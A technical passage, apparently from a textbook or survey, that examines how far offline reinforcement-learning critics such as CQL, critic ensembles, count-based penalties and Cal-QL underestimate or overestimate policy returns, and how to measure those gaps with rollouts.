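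Kumar and colleagues averaged the critic's state values over the dataset's states and subtracted the policy's measured discounted return, so a negative difference means the prediction was too low. They made the same comparison for a version of CQL that uses Equation 1, which lowers Q-values without raising those of recorded actions. They also tested ensembles of 2 to 20 critics, using the lowest output as the prediction, and BEAR, an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

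| Predicted minus measured | Medium-expert | Mixed | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL (log-sum-exp form) | −43.20 | −10.93 | −7.48 |
| CQL (Equation 1) | −151.36 | −22.87 | −156.70 |
| Ensemble of 2 | 3.71 million | 15.00 million | 26.03 trillion |
| Ensemble of 4 | 2.93 million | 59,930 | 437.57 million |
| Ensemble of 10 | 320,000 | 8,920 | 1.12 trillion |
| Ensemble of 20 | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |
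| BEAR | 65.93 | 1,399.46 | 4.32 |

The ensembles predicted returns of thousands to trillions for a robot whose discounted return is at most a few hundred. Adding critics usually reduced the error, but on the medium data ten critics did far worse than four. BEAR was badly wrong on the mixed data, but on the medium data its error of 4.32 was smaller than CQL's 7.48. Unlike BEAR, CQL underestimated the return there.

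Equation 1 produced lower values than the log-sum-exp form on every dataset, as expected from the theory. But the two versions also learned different policies. On the medium data, the policy trained with Equation 1 earned an average undiscounted return of 1,028 per episode, and the other earned 1,866. Each row of the table subtracts its own policy's return, so the difference between the two CQL rows is not due purely to the raising term.

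The training procedure adjusted the penalty weight $\alpha$ automatically in these experiments. The three runs may have ended with different weights, so we cannot attribute the larger gap on the medium-expert dataset to the data alone.

### The gaps beside the return

A gap of 43 would be trivial if the policy's discounted return were 3,000, but serious if it were 100. The published comparison gives only the differences, but the average episode returns in the same paper allow a rough estimate of the discounted returns. The discount factor was probably 0.99, the value that *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yeom, Jo and colleagues, 2024) lists for CQL.

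The estimate of discounted return depends on how long the episodes lasted. If the policy trained on the medium data survived all 1,000 steps, it earned its 1,866 points at 1.87 per step, and its discounted return was about 187. If it earned 3 per step and fell after 622 steps, its discounted return was about 299, because discounted rewards after the first few hundred steps add little to the total. The same two assumptions give a range for the mixed data. On the medium-expert data, the policy averaged more than 3,000 points per episode, so only the assumption of full-length episodes is possible.

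| Dataset | Average episode return | Estimated discounted return | CQL's gap as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 3,628 | 363 | 12% |
| Mixed | 1,563 | 156 to 298 | 4 to 7% |
| Medium | 1,866 | 187 to 299 | 2.5 to 4% |

Kumar and colleagues give two figures for the mixed data, 1,563 in one comparison and 1,866 in another. The lower figure fits their normalised scores of 48.6 for the mixed data and 58.0 for the medium data.

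On this estimate, CQL's average predictions differed from the measured return by at most about an eighth. Equation 1's predictions were much more pessimistic. They fell short of the return by about 42 per cent on the medium-expert data, and by between 50 per cent and more than 100 per cent on the medium data.

The gap also varied almost sixfold between datasets, even with the same robot and method. Adding a standard amount therefore can't correct a new CQL value. A policy with a gap of 43 would receive a higher prediction than one with a gap of 7 only if its true value were at least 36 higher.

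### Which states the two averages cover

The predicted value is an average over the states in the dataset, most of which occur in the middle of an episode. The description of the test does not include where the measured episodes began. If they began as Hopper episodes normally do, with the robot standing nearly still, the predicted value and the measured return are for different states and would differ even if the critic were perfect.

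Suppose a policy earns 3 per step and always falls after 600 steps. Its discounted return from the start is 299, but its true state value is only 119 fifty steps before the fall and averages 251 over all 600 states. A critic with no error would appear to underestimate by 49 if its average prediction over those states were compared with the return from the start. That gap is larger than any of the differences for the log-sum-exp form.

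The mismatch can also make a critic's predictions look too high. Suppose the robot earns only 1 per step for its first 50 steps, while it gathers speed, and 3 per step after that without ever falling. The true value is 221 at the start but averages 298 over the first 1,000 states. A perfect critic would appear to overestimate by 77, and a critic that was 70 too low in every state would still appear 7 too high.

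These examples are invented, but their effects are as large as the gaps the test found. The negative signs for CQL are weak evidence of a lower bound unless the measured episodes began in states drawn from the dataset. The comparison with the ensembles is much more robust, because no choice of starting states can produce an error of millions on a task with returns in the hundreds. The test is therefore convincing evidence that CQL prevented the Q-values from diverging on these datasets, but weaker evidence that they ended slightly below the true values rather than slightly above them.

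Kumar and colleagues present the result as an empirical check of Theorem 3.2 and its extensions to linear critics and neural networks. But the theorem applies to each recorded state, and the average difference can be negative even if the bound fails in many of them. For example, if a critic were 20 too low in 80 per cent of the states and 42.6 too high in the rest, its average difference would be −7.48. Testing the average is closer to checking what the extension to linear critics guarantees.

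### Later measurements, including overestimates

Yeom and colleagues measured how CQL's error changes with the penalty weight $\alpha$. They trained it with fixed weights of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 on three datasets, which were Hopper recordings from a random policy, Hopper recordings from a medium policy, and recordings from a medium policy on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They then compared the Q-values with the average return over sampled episodes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as a common range for a fixed $\alpha$, so the experiment covers that range and a little beyond.

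With $\alpha=0$, which removes the penalty, the error grew until training broke down. Among the positive weights, the error increased with $\alpha$. Yeom and colleagues attribute this increase to underestimation, which is the natural reading because a stronger penalty pushes values down. But the plots show squared error, so a prediction 20 too low looks the same as one 20 too high, and the curves don't establish that every CQL run gave a lower bound.

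In the earlier one-state example, a larger $\alpha$ made the gap smaller because the best policy moved towards the data and avoided most of the penalty. The gap did not shrink here. One likely reason is that the policy was a Gaussian distribution with an entropy bonus, which cannot copy the recorded behaviour exactly. The policy then stays some distance from the data at every $\alpha$, and the penalty for that distance grows as $\alpha$ increases.

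Yeom and colleagues also examined individual actions, using a simulated pendulum that the policy controls with a single torque between −2 and 2. They held the policy fixed and made it differ from the behaviour policy only in the initial state. This removes the penalties from later steps, so the error in the initial state comes from that state's own penalty. In one case, the recorded torques were spread evenly over the range, while the policy chose torques near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

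The tabular formula predicts the result. At a torque of 0, the policy's probability density is 1.99 and the behaviour policy's is 0.25, a ratio of 8, so the Q-value should be about $7\alpha$ too low. For torques that the policy almost never chooses, it should be $\alpha$ too high. As predicted, the trained critic had a large negative error near 0 and a positive error elsewhere, and both grew with $\alpha$. The positive errors are real overestimates of single actions, and they occurred even though the data covered the whole range of torques.

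In the other two cases, the recorded torques clustered around −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each cluster. For a policy centred on 1, the formula gives a Q-value about $2\alpha$ too low at the centre, compared with about $387\alpha$ too low for a policy centred on 0, between the clusters. Only the policy centred on 0 takes actions that are rare in the data. Yeom and colleagues therefore call the errors in the other cases unnecessary, since an ordinary critic would have had enough data to evaluate those policies.

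Their own method multiplies the penalty by a factor of at most 1, which shrinks when the data contain many of the policy's actions. It had a smaller squared error than CQL on all three robot datasets, and its policies scored higher. On the Hopper medium data, for example, the score rose from 58.5 to 101.3, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. But the method also gives more weight to recorded actions with high returns, which by itself improved the HalfCheetah score considerably, so the higher scores don't isolate how much excessive pessimism lowers returns.

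CQL can also overestimate on average. In preliminary experiments, Kumar and colleagues varied the threshold $\tau$ that controls the automatic adjustment of $\alpha$. With $\tau=10$, some runs on human demonstrations for a simulated robot hand and a kitchen robot diverged to Q-values above a million. With $\tau=5$, the Q-values on these tasks were lower bounds. With $\tau=2$, $\alpha$ sometimes rose into the millions, and Q-values fell as low as about −1,000,000.

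They chose the thresholds for their main experiments by looking at these Q-values, which required no rollouts. This is a sensible way to find a usable setting, but it means the Hopper test examined settings that had already produced stable Q-values. We therefore cannot use the test to estimate how often CQL overestimates at unscreened settings.

The maximum reward limits the return that any critic can correctly predict. If no reward exceeds 4, no policy can have a discounted return above 400 at $\gamma=0.99$, so a prediction of 1,399 must be wrong. A prediction of 350 is within this limit, but the policy's real return could still be 200.

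In 2024, Yeom and colleagues also had trouble with the robot hand tasks. They found that automatically adjusting $\alpha$ made training unstable, and that policies with little randomness could produce large overestimates. They held the weights of the penalty and the entropy bonus constant, and lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 or 0.95.

More recent work has not settled the size of the gap. In 2026, Kim and Oh found that CQL's scores on a simulated two-legged walker still depended strongly on $\alpha$. One cannot tell from a score alone whether the Q-values are too high or too low, because overestimates and excessive penalties can both make a policy worse.

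The 2020 figures may not describe current implementations either. CQL scored 48.6 on the mixed Hopper data in 2020, but Yeom and colleagues list a reproduced score of 95.0 on medium-replay, and Kim and Oh list 88.7. The recordings changed between versions of D4RL, and the code changed too. The gap of 10.93 was measured on a policy that scored about half as high as the later ones.

### Matching the prediction to the rollouts

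Anyone who can run the policy can measure the gap between its predicted value and its real return instead of relying on published figures. The predicted value and the measured return must be for the same policy and the same states, and must use the same definition of return.

The predicted value should be the average Q-value of actions sampled from the policy. Training logs often show the average Q-value of recorded actions instead, which CQL is designed to raise relative to the Q-values of other actions. The critic and the policy should come from the same point in training. During measurement, the policy should choose actions as it did when the critic evaluated it. Many evaluation scripts replace a stochastic policy with its average action, which gives a different policy and possibly a different return.

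For the states, the easiest choice is to record the critic's state value at the start of each rollout and compare it with the return of that same rollout. If $\hat V(s_0^i)$ is the prediction at the start of rollout $i$, the difference is

$$d_i=\hat V(s_0^i)-\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t^i$$

The average of $d_i$ estimates the critic's error over ordinary starting states. To estimate its error over the states in the dataset, we have to start rollouts from those states. Most simulators allow this because the program can set every joint's position and speed. This is seldom practical on a real robot, and it is impossible in medical treatment because a patient cannot be returned to an earlier condition.

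Confusing the episode score with the discounted return causes the largest mistakes. If a policy scores 3,000 by earning 3 per step for 1,000 steps, its return at $\gamma=0.99$ is about 300. A critic that predicts 350 is then 50 too high, but compared with the score it looks 2,650 too low. The return must also use the discount factor that the critic was trained with. With the values of 0.9 and 0.95 that Yeom and colleagues used for the robot hand, the same rewards would give returns of 30 and 60.

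Many training programs also rescale the rewards. If the critic trained on $c\,r+b$ instead of $r$, then for an episode of $N$ steps its correct output is

$$c\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t+b\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

If a program subtracts 1 from every reward, a policy that earns 3 per step over a long episode has a correct value of 200 instead of 300. A critic that predicts 210 is then 10 too high, but its prediction looks like a lower bound to anyone who measures the original rewards. The safest approach is to apply the same transformation to the rollout rewards.

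Entropy bonuses can also distort the comparison between Q-values and measured return. Some actor-critic programs add the bonus to the critic's targets, so the Q-values include future bonuses as well as future rewards. Kim and Oh leave it out of every step but the last in their multi-step targets because it inflates the scale of the values. With continuous actions, the bonus can also be negative. A common setting steers the entropy towards minus the number of action dimensions, which is −3 for Hopper. If the weight of the bonus is 0.1, it contributes −0.3 per step, or about −30 in total at $\gamma=0.99$. A perfect critic would then seem to underestimate the return by about 30, even without a conservative penalty. Adding the same bonus to each measured reward from the second step onwards corrects for this.

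Finally, the predicted value and the measured return must treat the time limit the same way. Rewards stop when a robot falls, but when an episode ends only because it reaches the simulator's 1,000-step limit, many programs train the critic as if the episode continued. From the starting state, this difference hardly matters at $\gamma=0.99$, because the rewards after step 1,000 contribute less than 0.02 to a value of 300. At $\gamma=0.999$, they would account for 37 per cent of the value.

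Time limits matter more when rollouts are cut short. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and an observer measures the return from step 900 of an ordinary episode, with 100 steps left. The policy that earns 3 per step would collect a discounted return of 190 before the cut-off, so a critic that correctly predicts 300 would appear to overestimate by 110. With this discount factor, a rollout needs about 460 steps before the missing rewards fall below 1 per cent of the value, assuming steady rewards.

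### How many rollouts are enough

Returns vary from one rollout to the next, so the average difference has a sampling error. If the differences have a standard deviation of 50, 100 independent rollouts give a standard error of $50/\sqrt{100}=5$. The measured return must then exceed the prediction by an average of at least $1.645\times 5$, or about 8.2, to show with one-sided 95 per cent confidence that the prediction is too low on average.

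The published comparison gives no standard errors. If its gaps came from 100 rollouts with this much variation, 43.20 and 10.93 would pass, but 7.48 would need at least 121 rollouts. Even with 121, if the true gap were 7.48, about half of such experiments would find a smaller gap and fail. About 280 rollouts would give an 80 per cent chance of passing.

These calculations apply to one trained policy and its critic. Running that policy a thousand times does not show how the gap would change if someone trained CQL again with a different random seed. For a claim about the training method, each training run counts as one observation. With four runs, the average gap must exceed 1.18 times the standard deviation between runs to pass the same test.

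Checking a lower bound state by state takes more rollouts. Suppose an observer runs 100 rollouts from each of 20 states, or 2,000 in total, and the returns again have a standard deviation of 50. To keep the chance of any false conclusion below 5 per cent, the gap in each state must exceed 14.0 instead of 8.2. The result covers only those 20 states.

Sampling the states at random supports a broader conclusion. If an observer draws 59 states at random from the dataset and the prediction is too low in all of them, the bound holds in at least 95 per cent of the dataset's states, with 95 per cent confidence. This is because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05, so a critic that violated the bound in more than one state in twenty would pass less than 5 per cent of the time. The test takes particularly little compute when the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, because one sufficiently long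 rollout from each state then measures its true value. CQL's policies are usually stochastic, so each state needs enough rollouts to estimate its value precisely.

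## Lower values from ensembles and from counts

CQL lowers a policy's value according to how far the policy strays from the recorded behaviour. Other methods lower it according to how uncertain the estimate seems. Ensemble methods train several critics and subtract more where their outputs differ more, while count-based methods subtract more where there are fewer records. Both produce values that resemble the lower end of a confidence interval. Only count-based penalties have a proof that the policy's real return lies above the value, and the penalties required for the proof can be too large to be useful.

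### The minimum of several critics

The critics in an ensemble usually share an architecture and training data but start from different random weights. Training makes their outputs similar for recorded actions, but their outputs for other actions often still differ. Suppose five critics output 8.9, 9.0, 9.0, 9.0 and 9.1 for a recorded action, and 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 for an unrecorded one. The unrecorded action has the higher average (10 against 9) but the lower minimum (8 against 8.9), so a policy that picks the action with the highest minimum avoids it. Subtracting two standard deviations from the average also ranks the recorded action higher (8.87 against 7.17).

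An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, point out that the two rules nearly coincide if the outputs follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected minimum of $N$ outputs is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_j Q_j\right]\approx m-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma$$

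where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The multiple of $\sigma$ is 0.60 for two critics, 1.56 for ten and 3.03 for 500. Adding critics therefore lowers the value further, although it adds no information about the environment.

An and colleagues started from soft actor-critic, a standard method with two critics, and simply added more. They used the lowest critic's estimate to set every critic's training target and as the score that the policy maximised. Across 18 D4RL datasets for simulated robots, their policies scored 84.5 on average, against 73.7 for CQL. Ten critics were enough for HalfCheetah, but Hopper needed 200 to 500, which may explain why ensembles of up to 20 diverged in the 2020 Hopper comparison.

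An and colleagues traced the need for so many critics to how the critics' outputs slope as the action changes. Suppose all critics output 10 for a recorded action, and all their outputs rise by 2 for each unit of extra torque. Half a unit away, they all output 11, so the minimum is also 11, even if the true value there is 6. Training moves the policy in this direction. They proved that when the slopes are nearly parallel, the critics' outputs differ little along at least one direction. For 50 critics and Hopper's three action dimensions, if all slopes have length one and every pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, the standard deviation of the outputs in that direction is at most 0.057 per unit of distance.

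Their remedy adds a term to the training objective that pushes the critics' slopes apart at recorded actions. With 50 critics on the Hopper medium data, the score was 7.3 without this term and 102.2 with it. On the medium-replay data, too strong a term reduced the score from 100.9 to 20.6. The spread thus depends heavily on a training setting, even when the data stay the same.

An and colleagues rarely reported predicted values, but they did for the two-legged Walker2d robot with expert data. The average Q-value was 392 and the average episode return was 5,236. If the discount factor was 0.99 and the episodes lasted 1,000 steps, the discounted return was about 524, so the prediction was about a quarter too low. The standard deviation among the critics was only 1.2 for recorded actions, but bootstrapping can explain why the gap was so much larger. With ten critics, taking the minimum lowers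 each target by about $1.56\times1.2$, and the repeated reductions add up to about 185, the same order of magnitude as the estimated gap of 132. Treating the spread of 1.2 as the likely error would understate the error by a factor of about 100.

### How shared targets can raise a value

In this method, all critics train towards the same lowered target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that sharing a lowered target can raise some values, because a network's output for one action depends on the targets for many others. In very wide networks, the output for an unrecorded action is approximately a weighted sum of the targets for recorded actions. Some weights can be negative, and lowering a target with a negative weight raises the output.

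They compared shared targets with independent ones, where each critic computes its targets from its own outputs and the subtraction happens only at the end. Let $C$ be the matrix of weights, and let $u$ be the part of a critic's outputs that comes from its random initial weights. With

$$B=1+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$$

the amounts subtracted from the average prediction are

$$\text{independent: }\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(Bu)^2\right]}\qquad\qquad\text{shared: }B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[u^2\right]}$$

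where the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. The independent penalty is a square root, so it cannot be negative. The shared penalty can be, because $B$ may contain negative entries.

For example, suppose $u$ has a standard deviation of 1 for action X and 3 for action Y, and the row of $B$ for X is $(1,-0.5)$. The shared penalty for X is $1-0.5\times3=-0.5$, so the value that was meant to be pessimistic is 0.5 above the average prediction. If the two random parts are independent, the independent penalty is $\sqrt{1^2+1.5^2}$, about 1.8.

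Ghasemipour and colleagues checked that this can happen by simulating 1,000 small random problems with linear critics and 25 recorded steps each. They excluded runs in which training would diverge. In 221 runs, shared targets raised the value of at least one action above the ensemble's average. This shows that the fault is easy to produce, but results on random problems are weak evidence of how often it occurs in real training. Shared targets worked well in another of their examples, where a policy moved along a line with a stretch of missing data.

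The difference was large on the harder Antmaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. Policies trained with shared targets failed completely in the medium and large mazes, with either 4 or 64 critics. A policy trained with independent targets and 64 critics scored 72.6 on one of the large-maze datasets. On 12 datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the shared minimum matched independent targets with 4 critics, but with 64 critics it did markedly worse on 7 of them. However, An and colleagues obtained high scores on the same robots with a shared minimum over hundreds of critics, using different code and settings.

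Some later methods also use independent targets. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one of them. But independent targets only guarantee a value below the ensemble's average. If that average is 50 too high and the penalty lowers it by 10, the value is still 40 too high.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

Neither penalty formula contains the rewards. For very wide networks, the spread depends on the initial weights, the discount factor and the similarity between inputs. Suppose an action appears once in the data and happens to earn 5, although it earns 1 on average. Every critic flexible enough to fit the data will output about 5 for that action, so the spread and the penalty based on it will be close to zero.

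The spread also has no natural scale. In a linear model, doubling the random initial weights doubles the spread and leaves the expected prediction unchanged. Ghasemipour and colleagues' ensemble describes the range of critics that different random starts would produce, given the data, the architecture and the policy. They state that it does not quantify uncertainty about the environment. If all the critics share an architecture that generalises badly, or are trained on recordings with no falls, they can all give the same wrong value.

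The settings that worked best support this reading. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried subtracting 4 or 8 standard deviations. If the spread were the standard error of a normally distributed estimate, subtracting 1.645 would give a lower bound with 95 per cent confidence. The larger multiples rule out translating the spread directly into a probability. They do not prove that the spread was too small, because good policies may need more pessimism than a calibrated bound provides. For narrow datasets, and for robots that fall easily, the researchers also needed a CQL-style penalty. The subtraction and the penalty both lower the resulting values, and a reader cannot tell from the final number how much each contributed.

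### Subtracting a penalty based on counts

A count-based penalty would treat the action with one lucky reward quite differently, because a single record leaves the average very uncertain. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analysed a general method of this kind, pessimistic value iteration. In the paper's setting, an episode has $H$ steps, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting.

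The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step $h$, it uses the data to estimate the target $\hat T_h(s,a)$, the expected reward plus the value of the next state. It then subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ and clips the result to the range of possible returns. The policy takes the action with the highest resulting value, and that value is used to estimate the targets for step $h-1$.

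The guarantee depends on one condition. Let $T_h(s,a)$ be the target that the true rewards and transitions would give, using the same next-step values. With probability at least $1-\xi$, the penalty must cover the estimation error everywhere at once:

$$\left|\hat T_h(s,a)-T_h(s,a)\right|\le\Gamma_h(s,a)\quad\text{for all }s,a,h$$

When this holds, every learned Q-value is at most $T_h(s,a)$. At the last step, $T_H$ is the true expected reward, so the learned values there cannot be too high. One step earlier, $T_{H-1}$ adds the true expected reward to next values that are no higher than the true values. Repeating this argument back to the first step gives a lower bound at every state and action. The bound applies to the learned policy's return because the targets use the values of the actions this policy takes.

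Jin and colleagues' main theorem concerns how far the policy falls short of the best one, $\pi^*$:

$$V^*(s)-V^{\hat\pi}(s)\le2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

If the penalty is 0.1 at each of ten steps along the best policy's path, the learned policy loses at most 2 points of return. Penalties on poorly recorded actions away from that path do not affect this limit.

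A count-based penalty differs from CQL's in two ways. The underestimation it causes shrinks towards zero for actions with many records, whereas CQL with a fixed penalty weight keeps underestimating a fixed policy's value even with unlimited data. A count-based penalty also applies whichever policy training selects, whereas CQL's vanishes as the policy approaches the behaviour policy.

The price is the size of the penalty. Jin and colleagues worked out a valid one for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. With a separate feature for each of $d$ state-action pairs, it reduces to

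$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\frac{c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\xi)}}{\sqrt{n_h(s,a)+1}}$$

where $K$ is the number of recorded episodes, $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of records at step $h$ and $c$ is an unspecified constant. Take ten pairs, ten steps, 1,000 episodes, $\xi=0.1$ and, for illustration, $c=1$. Even for an action that appears at the same step of every episode, the penalty is 12, while the return of a whole episode cannot exceed 10. The clipped lower bound is 0, which is true of every policy. The formula covers a broad class of problems and is very cautious for such a small table, but an engineer who reduces the penalty until the policies improve can no longer rely on this proof.

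### Confidence as an input to the critic

The desired confidence is normally fixed before training. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made it an input, so that one critic outputs values for many confidence levels. Their definition is

$$Q(s,a,\delta)=\sup\left\{q:\Pr\left[Q^*(s,a)\ge q\right]\ge1-\delta\right\}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the Q-value under the best possible policy, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. By definition, $q$ is the highest value that is a lower bound on $Q^*(s,a)$ with probability $1-\delta$. Since $Q^*(s,a)$ is fixed, the probability refers to the random sampling of the training dataset used to compute $q$.

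For a table, the update is

$$\hat Q(s,a,\delta)\leftarrow\max_{\delta_1,\delta_2\le\delta}\left[\hat T(s,a,\delta_2)-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta_1)}{\max(n(s,a),1)}}\,\right]$$

where $\hat T(s,a,\delta_2)$ is the average recorded reward plus the discounted highest next value at level $\delta_2$. The maximum allows the update to borrow a tighter bound from a stricter confidence level if one exists.

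At $\delta=0.1$, the square root without $\alpha$ is 0.76 for 4 records and 0.15 for 100. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and episodes last one step. Action A has averaged 10 over 4 trials, and action B has averaged 9.5 over 100.

| $\delta$ | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 9.58 | 9.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 9.24 | 9.35 |
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 8.93 | 9.29 |

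The preferred action changes from A to B at $\delta \approx 0.21$. In a long task with $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 records for every action, the 0.15 adds up to about 15.

Hong and colleagues prove that, when Q-values are stored in a table, all the values at a given $\delta$ are lower bounds on $Q^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha$ is large enough. The supporting lemma needs at least one record of each action. The necessary $\alpha$ can be large. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, targets can lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives an $\alpha$ of about 71 for a single estimate. The simplest way to cover 1,000 estimates at once is to divide $\delta$ by 1,000, which doubles the penalty at $\delta=0.1$ and multiplies it by 3.3 at $\delta=0.5$. A single $\alpha$ therefore cannot match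 this calculation at every confidence level. If someone tunes $\alpha$ for good scores, a value labelled "90 per cent" may have quite a different chance of being a lower bound.

### Whose return the bound covers

A lower bound on $Q^*$ may exceed the learned policy's return. If the best policy would earn 10 and the learned policy earns 6, a value of 8 satisfies the 2022 definition but overstates the learned policy's return by 2.

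The proof nevertheless supports a stronger conclusion in one case. An intermediate step shows that each learned value is at most the true expected reward plus the discounted highest learned value in the next state:

$$\hat Q(s,a,\delta)\le\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a',\delta)\right]$$

If the policy always takes the action with the highest value at this same $\delta$, the maximum in the inequality is the value of the action it will take next. Applying the inequality at each later step replaces learned values with true rewards, until only the policy's real return remains on the right-hand side. The value is then a lower bound on that return as well as on $Q^*$. This result requires a table of values, a sufficiently large $\alpha$, a record of every action and a fixed $\delta$.

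Hong and colleagues designed their main policy to change the level $\delta$ while it runs. It chooses the next level based on how well the values at each level fit the rewards and transitions observed so far. Its action may then not be the best one at the level whose value an observer reads, so the argument no longer applies.

For neural networks, they also replaced the update, because they could not estimate state-action counts well enough to tell recorded actions from unrecorded ones in the same state. Their estimates of how often each state occurred, $n(s)$, were more reliable, so they used CQL's penalty with a weight proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n(s)}$. They proved a bound for this version only on state values, again in the tabular setting, and the $\alpha$ it needs grows without limit as the policy approaches the behaviour policy. They left open whether either bound holds for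 neural networks.

They tested this version on 17 Atari games, using data recorded during a deep Q-network's training. In the scores below, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is that of a standard deep Q-network. The adaptive ensemble switches between ordinary critics with different random starts.

| Recordings | CQL | Fixed $\delta$ | Adaptive $\delta$ | Adaptive ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
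| Random 1% | 56.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 15.2 |
| Random 5% | 105.7 | 105.9 | 110.1 | 57.2 |
| First 10% | 65.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 | 75.3 |

With a fixed $\delta$, the policies scored about the same as CQL's, so the improvement came from changing $\delta$ during play. Changing $\delta$ also removes the bound on the policy's own return. On the 1 per cent data, the 95 per cent intervals for CQL and the adaptive version overlap almost completely.

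### Whether the stated confidence held

Hong and colleagues did not report how often a value labelled with 90 per cent confidence was really a lower bound, and the Atari scores do not show it.

A newer method uses held-out data to calibrate an ensemble. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, applied conformal prediction, a technique that sets error limits from the errors on data kept out of training. For each held-out step, the calibration computes the one-step error

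$$\left|r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right|$$

and finds a threshold that a chosen share of these errors stay below. The method then divides the ensemble's spread by this threshold and is more conservative where the ratio is high. Upadhyay describes the threshold as a scale factor rather than a guarantee for each state, and notes that its coverage holds only at the moment of calibration, since the critics keep changing.

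Even perfect coverage of one-step errors would leave the return uncertain. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, so its true value is 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. A critic that outputs 90 everywhere is 10 too low and one that outputs 110 everywhere is 10 too high, but both have a one-step error of only 0.1 in magnitude.

Calibration did not remove the need for tuning either. In a single-seed comparison, subtracting one standard deviation from the targets lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on Walker2d medium data and from 58.1 to 13.7 on Hopper medium-replay data. Upadhyay chose how many standard deviations to subtract separately for each task. Like Hong and colleagues, Upadhyay reported scores rather than how often the values fell below the measured returns.

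A direct test would need many datasets, because $\delta$ describes how often training on a fresh sample produces a value that is too high. In a small simulator, a researcher could draw 100 independent datasets, train on each at $\delta=0.1$ with a fixed-confidence policy, and compare the predicted value at the starting state with the policy's real return. If the chance of an overestimate is at most 10 per cent, 16 or more overestimates would occur in at most about 4 per cent of such experiments. Fewer than 16 overestimates would support the stated confidence only for that starting state, whereas the theorem covers all states and actions together.

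## When values are too low for further training: the Cal-QL experiments

After offline training, engineers often run the policy, record what happens and continue training on the new data, which is called online fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts with the critic from offline training, including any error in the scale of its values. While the data stay fixed, values far below the real return may do no harm, as long as the critic still ranks the actions correctly. During fine-tuning, however, the critic learns from new rewards at their true size alongside old values that the penalty has lowered, and this mismatch can make a good policy worse.

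### A drop and a recovery

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem on a simulated robot arm. The arm must use camera images to pick up one object and put it in a container while ignoring a second object. It earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasts at most 40 steps. Training ran offline for 50,000 steps and then online for 100,000.

The Cal-QL experiments compared CQL with three methods that mainly keep the policy close to the recorded actions. All four finished the offline stage with a success rate of about 50 per cent. During online training, the other three improved slowly. CQL's success rate fell at first, and the robot needed a lot of new experience to get back to where it had started. Its success rate then rose quickly to 97 per cent.

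At the end of the offline stage, CQL's average Q-value over the dataset was far below the true returns. It rose sharply when online training began, and the success rate recovered as the Q-values moved into the true range. The timing suggests that the low values caused the drop in success rate, but it doesn't prove this, because a policy that succeeds more often also earns higher returns, which would raise its Q-values anyway.

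### How a low value can make a policy worse

Suppose the policy's usual action in some state is worth 0.8, but the critic gives it a Q-value of 0.05. During a rollout, the robot tries another action, which is worth 0.3. Training moves the new action's Q-value towards 0.3, well above 0.05, so the next policy updates favour the new action and the real return in that state falls from 0.8 towards 0.3. The return recovers only after further rollouts have raised the Q-value of the better action.

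If the critic could not output less than 0.4 for the usual action, the new action would not displace it. This floor gives only partial protection, because an exploratory action worth 0.5 would still look better than one worth 0.8.

Low Q-values do not have to cause a drop. The policy takes its usual action most often, so new experience should raise that action's Q-value as well as the exploratory action's. If both rose equally fast, their order would not change. The exploratory action's target includes the critic's estimate for the next state, which is probably also too low. The mechanism therefore works only if the exploratory action's value rises faster, for example because the reward follows soon after that action.

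### Stopping the penalty at a floor

Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, modifies CQL so that a policy's learned value should not fall below the true value of a chosen reference policy $\mu$. Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic calibrated with respect to $\mu$ if, for every state in the dataset,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\hat Q(s,a)\right]\ge V^{\mu}(s)$$

This property, reference calibration, only rules out very low values. It does not require predictions to be right on average, unlike Bellman calibration, which compares each prediction with the reward and next value that follow it.

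The natural reference is the behaviour policy, because the data contain its actual returns and nobody has to estimate them by bootstrapping. Cal-QL changes only the part of the CQL penalty that lowers Q-values. In each recorded state, the penalty becomes

$$\alpha\sum_a\Big(\pi(a|s)\,\max\{V^{\mu}(s),\,Q(s,a)\}-\beta(a|s)\,Q(s,a)\Big)$$

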